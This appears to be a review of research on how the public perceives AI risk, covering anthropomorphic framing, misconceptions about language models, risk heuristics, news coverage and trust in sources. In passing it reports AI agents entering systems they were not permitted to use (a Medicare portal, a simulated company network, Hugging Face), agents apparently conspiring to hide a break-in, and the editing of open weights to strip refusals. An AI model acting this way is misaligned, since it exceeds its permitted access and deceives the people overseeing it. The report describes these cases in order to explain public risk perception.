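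To separate autonomy from sentience, Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 participants. Each participant read a short description of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous AI made people feel more threatened than the sentient one did. Sentience had the larger effect on whether people thought the AI had a mind and whether they thought AI deserved moral concern. Participants who read that an AI was sentient tended to assume that it was also autonomous, and this inference was stronger than the reverse. Although the autonomous AI made people feel more threatened, describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on their policy preferences, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects.

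People who link feelings with independent action could misunderstand loss of control. A person who thinks that an AI must be conscious before it can defy its operators may hear an expert say that today's systems feel nothing and conclude that they are safe. Pauketat and colleagues did not test whether people reason this way, but the Medicare breach shows why it would be a mistake, since the agent got into the portal whether or not it felt anything.

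### Can a video or an article change the picture?

Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether metaphors affect trust, but Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same introduction, narrator and style. One presented the models as machines and described how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

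Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating for thinking and memory to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It also raised the average for emotions and related capacities, including free will, to 2.15, compared with 1.62, though most viewers still doubted that language models have emotions. The video had no effect on ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. It had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the overall effect remained when the researchers excluded them.

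The companion video did not appear to make people trust AI more. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' answers at 4.31, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people who used metaphors such as "friend" tended to trust AI more. One explanation is that people who already trust AI call it a friend, while many viewers find it odd when a stranger's video calls it a companion. A short video also influences people much less than months of talking to a chatbot.

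Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on the mental capacities people attributed to AI. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, but those who had seen the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent answers to 57% for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all participants. This suggests that explaining how a model works can make people more alert to bad answers, though no one has shown that the effect lasts or carries over to more important decisions.

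The videos differed in what they claimed about language models. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording has an effect when the claims stay the same. They took published articles about language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products) and wrote two versions of each. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages of this material and answered questions before and after. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these versions.

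The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans may lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works. They tested whether the data better fitted the wording having an effect or having none. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on whether AI will become as good as human teachers. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, where the results favoured no effect on only seven outcomes and were inconclusive on loss of control.

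Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" condition. They then viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data fitted a change of opinion about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and about 37 times better for safety testing. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Frightening articles can therefore worsen people's opinion of AI without clearly changing their beliefs about a particular danger.

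The Doomsday result is less secure than the comparison of wordings because Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. Participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the drop in confidence may come from that difference. Other experiments, discussed in a later section, test persuasive messages against control groups.

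Chen and colleagues found an effect and Hou and colleagues mostly did not, but the two findings are compatible. A video that presents AI as a companion is about what AI is, while readers may not notice a phrase such as "how they think" in an article about something else. The studies also measured different things. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether language models have intentions or feelings, so their wording may have changed those beliefs without changing opinions about jobs or safety tests. Neither study shows how people are affected by reading that AI "thinks" and "decides" every day for years.

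### Common misconceptions about language models

Mistaken ideas about AI can make people overestimate or underestimate it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes six that experts and lay people share, and finds some truth in each.

| Misconception | What is true | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text | Underestimating what it can do when connected to other programs |
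| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are likely | Underestimating how much its answers vary with the request and the settings |
| It copies its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Overestimating how much is copied and overlooking new combinations |
| It remembers everything I tell it, or nothing | The model does not change during a chat, but the product may store the conversation | Overestimating what it learns from chats, or underestimating what the company keeps |
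| Safety training is just a removable filter | Companies do add separate filters | Overestimating how easily someone can undo the training without changing anything else |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Overestimating its feelings and beliefs, or underestimating its abilities |

"Just autocomplete" is probably the most misleading of these for someone judging a claim about AI agents. A language model does produce text piece by piece, by estimating what is likely to come next, but that text can be a command, such as an instruction to open a web page. In an agent, another program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's text. The model then writes its next command, and so on until the task is finished or someone stops it. In this way the system can search a database, run software or attack a network, even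 though the model is still predicting text. AISI tested Mythos Preview in a system of this kind, and in some attempts it took over a simulated company network.

The belief that a model's safeguards are a removable filter affects how people judge claims about them. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that also hold its knowledge and skills. They may also add a separate filter that blocks some requests and answers. Lin illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive topics. Its official app has filters, but the weights also produce refusals. Because DeepSeek published the weights, other groups could retrain or edit the model to answer the forbidden questions while keeping most of its other abilities. So it would also be a mistake to think that safety training is permanent. When a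 company says that its model refuses dangerous requests, a legislator needs to know whether outsiders can get the weights.

Lin argues from published research rather than a new survey, so the list does not show how many people hold each misconception. It also does not show which ones lead to bad decisions.

### Finding the errors that matter

Risk researchers have a method for answering both questions, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). They start by turning experts' knowledge into a diagram, with arrows showing which items influence which others. The diagram includes the points where the audience can do something about the risk.

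The researchers then interview a small number of lay people. They begin with an open request, such as "Tell me about radon", and ask about details only later, to avoid suggesting ideas. Next they compare each interview with the diagram, noting which links people leave out, get wrong or add. They use a questionnaire with a larger sample to find out how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message that corrects the errors most likely to affect people's decisions, and test it on new readers.

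Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why decisions are central to this method. Radon decays within days, and homeowners can solve the problem by keeping more of it from building up. But some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, because they had heard that radioactive waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. They would see little point in testing their home. A leaflet that explained radioactivity in general could leave this error uncorrected.

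Suppose researchers want to help office managers keep an AI agent from breaking into a system it has no permission to use. The experts' diagram would start with a manager who gives the agent a task and access to the office network. The agent meets an obstacle, such as a page that requires a password, and looks for a way around it. If it finds one, it may enter the forbidden system and expose private data. Training that rewards the agent for finishing tasks makes it more likely to look for a way around, while limits on its access make it less likely to succeed. Monitoring helps people stop it sooner.

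In the interviews, several managers say that an agent only does what its user asks. Others say that somebody must have hacked it, or that it would have to turn evil first, as in a film. None can explain how developers train a model. Comparing their answers with the diagram shows that they do not know an obstacle can lead an agent to search for a way around it. A manager who does not know this may check who uses the agent but not which systems it can reach. She does not need to know the mathematics of training, since none of her decisions depends on it. For a legislator voting on a law about incident reports, the most important gap in knowledge might be different, such as not knowing that a break-in can stay hidden unless the company reports it.

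It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the whole procedure for an AI risk. Cheng and colleagues studied how lay people picture AI, but did not compare the results with an expert diagram. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts, using ratings of risk and benefit. Ratings can show that the two groups disagree about how dangerous something is, but not which step in the causal chain they disagree about.

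### The dispute over human-like language

Experts disagree about whether to describe AI with words normally used for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that words such as "read" and "understand" mislead both the public and the researchers who use them. If a company says that a model "understands" contracts, a customer may assume that the model will notice an absurd clause as a lawyer would. Freire and colleagues add that even an ordinary sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker who means something. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) reports that the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and others also object that such language dehumanises people.

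Chen and colleagues' experiment supports part of this case, because the companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models. Hou and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that a few human-like words quickly distort opinions about AI.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a reason to use some human-like language anyway. He observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to treat the program as if it wanted to protect its queen or believed that a bishop was under threat. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Describing the computer's electrical state would be more exact but useless to the person playing against it. Freire and colleagues stress that someone can adopt the intentional stance without claiming that the program really has desires or beliefs.

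The argument becomes stronger when a system acts over many steps. If an agent has to find a report and the report is behind a login page, a person who thinks of the agent as a tool will expect an error message. A person who thinks of it as pursuing a goal will make a better prediction, that it will try another way in, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal. But treating the agent like a human employee with feelings would create false expectations, for instance that it will get bored or worry about being fired.

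Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, within aims and limits that people design. The term keeps human responsibility in view, though some readers may still take "tool" to mean that the limits always hold. Lin would reserve words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully defined functions. By that rule, an incident report could say that an agent "tried three ways to get into the database", because investigators can check this in its logs, but not that the agent was curious about the database's contents, which they could not check.

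## How do news and mental shortcuts shape the sense of danger?

A person can understand fairly well how an AI agent works and still have little idea how dangerous it is. Experts disagree, and there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. People often judge such dangers with heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easier one. They ask themselves whether they can think of an example, or how AI makes them feel, and treat the answer as an estimate of the risk. Many of these examples come from the news, which also partly shapes how people feel about AI.

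### Examples that come to mind

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think something is more common or more likely when they can easily recall examples of it. In one experiment, participants heard lists of 39 names, such as 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Afterwards, 80 of 99 participants wrongly thought that the list had included more people of the sex with the more famous names.

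People often judge how common something is by how easily they remember it. This shortcut often works, because common things are usually easy to remember. It fails when fame or heavy news coverage makes less common things memorable. Local news reports fatal crashes, for example, but seldom reports deaths from stroke. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed roughly 15 times as many.

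An early survey by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, fits this account. Americans estimated the likelihood of 15 global risks. They rated natural disasters the most likely, at 69%, while harmful consequences of AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, at 45%. Far more of them could probably remember a hurricane than an AI disaster. But someone who reasoned carefully might have ranked these risks the same way, since natural disasters happen every year.

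To separate the two, a researcher would have to change how easily examples come to mind. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues did this in 1991 by asking people to recall either 6 or 12 times they had behaved assertively. Those asked for 12 recalled more examples but rated themselves as less assertive, because recalling that many was hard. A researcher could ask people to recall either 2 or 10 AI incidents. If ease of recall matters, those who struggled to recall 10 should judge AI less dangerous than those who recalled 2. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

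### Liking and disliking a technology

People also judge risks by whether they like the thing itself. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* describes the original studies. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found that people rated nuclear power and motorcycles as high in risk and low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations as low in risk and high in benefit. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic later linked this pattern to how good or bad people felt about each hazard. Melissa Finucane and colleagues confirmed the link and called it the affect heuristic. Psychologists use "affect" to mean a quick feeling that something is good or bad.

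If feelings drive judgements of both risk and benefit, changing one judgement should also change the other. Alhakami and Slovic had preliminary evidence of this, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*. When they gave people information meant to make technologies seem more beneficial, people also thought them less risky. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found that higher perceived benefit went with lower perceived risk in areas as different as health and economics. The strength of this link varied with people's tendency to stop and check an answer that feels right.

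The same pattern appears for AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments such as "AI creates many jobs". Among the public, those who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship). Among the experts, the correlation was weaker, at −0.30. We would expect this if people rely more on feelings when they know less.

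The correlation doesn't prove that feelings are the cause. Each participant rated 15 developments selected at random from 71, so someone who got several grim ones would report high risk and low benefit regardless of how they felt about AI. But this affected both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the public's correlation was so much stronger.

*Beyond Risk Reduction* cites a growing number of studies in which people see AI as both very risky and very beneficial. Perceived risk and benefit can still be negatively correlated. Suppose everyone rates AI's risks and benefits between 6 and 9 out of 10, and those who give 9 for benefit give 6 for risk. Both averages are high, but people who see more benefit still tend to see less risk. A hospital's success with AI might therefore make the public less worried about AI agents breaking into computers, although that success is no evidence about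 whether agents will do so.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic summarised a decade of research on why the public and experts rank dangers differently. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, although they did not think it killed many people in an average year. Experts ranked it 20th. Their rankings followed expected deaths quite closely, while the public's depended more on the kind of danger.

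Slovic grouped these qualities into two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when they think it is catastrophic, fatal, hard to control and imposed on them. They find it unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. People rated nuclear power high on both.

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, placed AI on these dimensions. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Yet participants put it among the least risky, along with browsing the internet, although Slovic's theory suggests they should have put it among the riskiest. They rated stolen passwords, identity theft and malware as the riskiest.

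The definition of AI may explain this. Participants read that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces texts, images and videos, and then compared it with crimes that empty bank accounts. They did not rate an AI agent that breaks into a computer system by itself.

More evidence links perceived risk to dread than to unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to AI. Nine qualities together explained about 82% of the differences in how risky people thought these were, and a single dimension resembling dread accounted for most of that. Newness and uncertainty did not form a clear second dimension, and partly belonged to the first. Carbone and colleagues also found that hazards seemed riskier to people who dreaded them more, while unfamiliarity made little difference.

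People seem to consider how likely an event is as well as how terrible it would be. Human extinction is about as dreadful as a hazard can be, yet it came last of the five AI risks in the October Ipsos poll, far behind hacking.

People also tend to think that bad things happen to others. In the Italian study, both IT and non-IT workers believed they were less at risk from cyber threats than people like them, and the belief was stronger among IT workers. This optimism bias may be one reason more Americans call AI bad for society than bad for themselves, though some of them may have secure jobs and find chatbots useful.

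### Growth that speeds up

People underestimate a danger that grows exponentially when they mistakenly assume it will grow by a constant amount. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of these tasks doubles every four months. After four months, it can do two-hour tasks. Someone who assumes constant growth then expects the length to increase by another hour every four months instead of doubling.

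| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

If a quantity doubles every four months, someone who expects it to keep rising by the same amount as in the first four months will guess half the true figure after a year and about a ninth after two years. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it by asking people to continue a series of growing numbers. In some of the tests, two-thirds of the answers were below 10% of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. In 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans made the same mistake about coronavirus infections, and that correcting it increased their support for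 social distancing.

The bias could matter for AI policy because laws take years to pass. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz quote Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that one can respond to exponential development only too early or too late. But participants in these experiments were told or could see how the numbers were growing, whereas nobody knows how long AI will keep improving at its current pace. If it slows down, the straight-line guess could be more accurate. A legislator who expects slow progress may understand exponential growth and have considered that possibility.

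### What the news puts on the agenda

Most people have never seen an AI agent attack a network, so they depend on journalists to learn about such attacks. For a study published in 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered most important were almost exactly those the news covered most. McCombs and Shaw used the term "agenda-setting" for the media's influence on which issues people think about.

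News coverage and public concern may be correlated because editors cover what their readers already care about. In experiments published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether coverage affects concern by secretly editing a week of television news. Viewers who saw added stories about weaknesses in US defence came to consider defence more important. Agenda-setting theory is therefore mainly about how important people consider an issue. It predicts that after weeks of headlines about AI, more people will name it as a leading issue, but not that they will understand it better or favour a particular law.

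It therefore matters which dangers the news covers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, after checking its sorting against 300 examples they had labelled themselves. They found harms in 12,385 articles. The table shows the share of US articles that covered four of the categories, and how left- and right-leaning outlets differed.

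| Type of harm | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Misuse | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 22% | 21% |

Another 20% of US articles covered failures and limits of the AI systems themselves, the category that includes loss of control. In all six countries, the least common topic was people relying too much on AI or losing their independence to it. Yet most Americans in the October Ipsos poll saw a high risk that people would lose their independence to AI. Perhaps they draw this fear from their own lives, or think of it only when a pollster suggests it.

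Articles with the same risk label can also tell different stories. In articles about misuse, outlets on the right often wrote about companies or the government making AI "woke", while outlets on the left wrote about AI spreading far-right content. In coverage of AI system failures, outlets on the left tended to describe weak safeguards and unreliable answers, and those on the right concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give these as examples and did not count them. Only about 6% of the US articles came from outlets on the right, and the sample left out most articles behind paywalls.

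Journalists' choice of sources matters too. In *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of British coverage and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT, and comparable ones for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), relatively little research has yet studied AI discourse at scale. The paper cites a study that found four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate harms to society, a balance of risks and benefits, and "effective accelerationism", the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible.

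News coverage of AI has probably become more negative. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles that found more optimism than pessimism. They also cite a later comparison of newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which found that coverage increased and became more negative. Neither study covers the events of 2026.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to Amodei's essay

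Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 that society can amplify or weaken the signals about a hazard, a process they called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners pass on information about an event and add their own interpretation. The public's reaction can then lead to new laws, lawsuits or lost sales, which cause further coverage. An accident that kills nobody can have large effects if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic illustrated this by comparing a train wreck with a small nuclear reactor accident, which people may see as a warning of further accidents.

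In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models. A METR investigation published on 26 August found that about 700 agents had taken part and that a larger group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. According to Sanger and Volz, the agents appeared to conspire to hide what they had done. More than 1,300 computer scientists then called for a slowdown in a letter that deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

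On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports, but said the risk from present models was low.

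*The Wall Street Journal* covered the story within hours, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* describes later interviews with CNN, the *Journal* and WIRED. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay on slowing down AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. Sanger and Volz present the essay as a call for a global slowdown, while *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) calls it a plan to keep building.

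Others tried to play down the danger. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation to scare the public, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Sacks repeated his accusation after Trump called the danger a hoax. Neither article gives evidence of coordination. Journalists also tend to pursue a story that is already spreading, so many interviews in one week do not show that somebody planned them.

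News about public fear can itself add to the sense of danger. On 18 September, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article about the Politico poll. The pollsters had asked people how likely AI was to destroy humanity, not how they felt about AI.

It is harder to say whether society amplified the danger too much. The theory can describe how a message spread, but judging whether the alarm was justified requires an estimate of the risk of extinction, and experts disagree about that.

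### Why did the resignation spread so far?

Hopkins counted 104 million views of the thread on 9 September. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reported more than 115 million, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million. By 13 September, paddo put the figure at 169 million. X can count the same user several times, and a user can view a post without reading it, so these figures don't show how many people read the thread.

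We cannot compare this directly with the incident reports, because nobody seems to have added up their audiences across company websites, television and newspapers. The best evidence that the resignation attracted more attention comes from lawmakers in Washington. Sanger and Volz report that many of them had thought about AI mainly in connection with unpopular data centres until the week of the resignation, which prompted Democrats and some Republicans to react.

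Explanations for the size of Coxon's audience are mostly conjecture. NDTV suggests that he stood out because he was an insider, came from a company known for caution, and left two months before he would have received his shares. That may have helped, but other insiders had resigned before him. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, publicly criticized the company's attitude to safety when he left in 2024. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, so an insider's resignation is not enough to explain such a large audience.

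The content probably mattered as well. Coxon wrote about everyone dying within a few years, which is high in dread, while the Hugging Face reports described a break-in that killed nobody. He also told a simple story about a man who gave up money because he was afraid. METR's account of hundreds of agents and their messages is much harder to follow and retell.

The earlier incidents may have made people more receptive to Coxon's thread. According to IBTimes Australia, he called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". People who had heard about the attack could connect his prediction to something that had already happened, which would fit Slovic's idea that an accident can be taken as a sign of worse to come. If so, the thread spread partly because of incident reports that drew less attention than it did. X's software may also have shown the thread to more users because it was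 already drawing replies. A survey experiment could test whether people would rather share the thread or an incident report, but it could not reproduce the weeks of news that came before.

Coxon's thread contained no new test result. He told reporters that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that current models posed no risk of extinction. Some coverage included such caveats. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*, for example, separated his predictions from what today's systems can do, and noted that the 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate, not Anthropic's. Someone who saw only the first posts would have learned that people in the industry were afraid, but not what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

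## Whom do people believe about AI risk?

People judge most technical claims by asking whether the speaker is likely to know and whether he has a reason to mislead them. Readers of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, for example, could consider his knowledge and motives, though they could not check for themselves whether AI might kill everyone within a few years. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that the public seldom receives the data and code behind a scientific finding, so people have to decide whether to trust the methods, the researchers or their institutions.

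It is often reasonable to believe a claim because of who makes it. A patient who takes a drug on her doctor's advice has not repeated the clinical trial, and would be worse off if she insisted on doing so. But this method fails when people mistake confidence or fame for knowledge, when the speaker gains from misleading them, or when an expert moves outside their own subject. Someone who builds language models may know a lot about what the models can do but little about how employers will use them.

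### When can a listener learn from a speaker?

Psychologists divide source credibility into expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will tell it). In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and changed only the named source. For example, they attributed an article about nuclear-powered submarines to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of readers who moved towards the article's view was 23% for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers no longer connected the argument with its source.

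A speaker can be honest but not competent, or the reverse. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked whether AI developers put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of their systems. A person could answer yes to the first question and no to the second because she thinks the developers are honest but not competent enough. The researchers measured trust in the industry by averaging these answers with the answer to a third question, so their measure doesn't distinguish doubts about honesty from doubts about competence.

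In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that a listener can learn from someone she doesn't know personally only if the speaker knows something she doesn't and has a reason to tell the truth. Shared interests provide such a reason. Without them, a penalty for lying, a chance that somebody will check, or having to spend money or effort to speak can provide one.

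In one experiment, researchers tossed a coin out of sight and paid participants to guess the result, with advice from someone who might have seen it. When the adviser also earned money from correct guesses, participants usually followed the advice. When the adviser earned money from wrong guesses, participants usually ignored the advice unless the adviser faced a large enough fine for lying. Listeners decide whether to follow advice based on what they believe about the adviser, so they can end up with the wrong answer if they misjudge what the adviser knows or wants.

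Penalties for false statements are easier to enforce for some technical safety claims than for others. A California law passed in 2025 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million. An investigator could show that a company invented a test result, but could not easily prove that an executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% privately believes it is 1%.

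### Whom people say they trust

Few Americans think AI developers share their interests. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 5% thought organisations that represent their interests were leading AI development, while 47% thought they were not. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all.

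Executives who warn about AI do not seem to earn more trust. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) ("Young Americans distrust AI giants; Alex Karp tops the list at 81%") reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. About 75% did not trust Dario Amodei, who has warned about AI, to handle it responsibly. For Microsoft's Satya Nadella the figure was 65%, the lowest of the nine leaders listed. But the survey does not show how much respondents knew about either man, or whether they had heard Amodei's warnings.

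People trust politicians little more. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. This affects whether party leaders can act as cues, which the next section discusses. Balara reports that in April's Fox News poll, by contrast, 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans. That leaves only 3% for any other answer, so many people who trust neither party probably had to pick one.

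In March 2025, 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Trust in official information has fallen more generally. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of adults with high trust in federal information about health care dropped from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026. People may therefore doubt a government test of an AI model for reasons unrelated to AI.

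Trust in companies is low, but people disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which the tech industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

US adults most trust AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 people, published as Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents also trusted researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Safety messages may therefore have particular trouble reaching some of the most worried people.

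*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives AI scientists' trustworthiness as 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists. University researchers can still be the most trusted source on AI even if people trust AI researchers less than climatologists. Some respondents may also picture company employees when they hear "AI scientists".

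In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 US adults by the firm Proof Strategies, 51% said they trusted information from local television, 39% trusted national newspapers and 31% trusted the US government, according to Government Technology. The question was not about AI, and local television stations seldom have a reporter who can assess a test of an AI model.

Most of these figures also don't measure whether people believe a claim. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) distinguishes trust in a technology's performance from trust in the intentions of the people who develop it. Trust in a speaker's statements is a third kind. A person may not trust Sam Altman to act responsibly and still believe him when he says that a model can break into a web browser.

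#### Outside the United States

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how confident they were that various institutions would develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

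| Institution | At least moderate confidence, advanced economies | At least moderate confidence, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and health care organisations | 78% or more | Up to 88% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

The results again depend heavily on whether moderate confidence is counted. In advanced economies, only 30% had high confidence in big technology companies. Confidence also varied widely by country. More than 90% of people in China, India and Nigeria had at least moderate confidence in these companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. In the United States, half or more lacked confidence in their government, while most people in Norway and Singapore had confidence in theirs.

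The University of Melbourne and KPMG also found that confidence in institutions and current laws (coefficient 0.62) predicted trust in AI systems much more strongly than knowledge of AI did (0.11). These correlations do not show that better laws would raise trust, but they fit the idea that people who cannot judge a technology themselves decide whether to trust it based on who is in charge of it.

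### Developers who warn about their own product

An AI developer knows more about its models than almost anyone else, so it meets Lupia and McCubbins's first condition. People disagree about whether it has a reason to tell the truth. Some treat a developer's warning as testimony against interest, like a car maker's admission that its brakes fail. Others see it as marketing, or as an attempt to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

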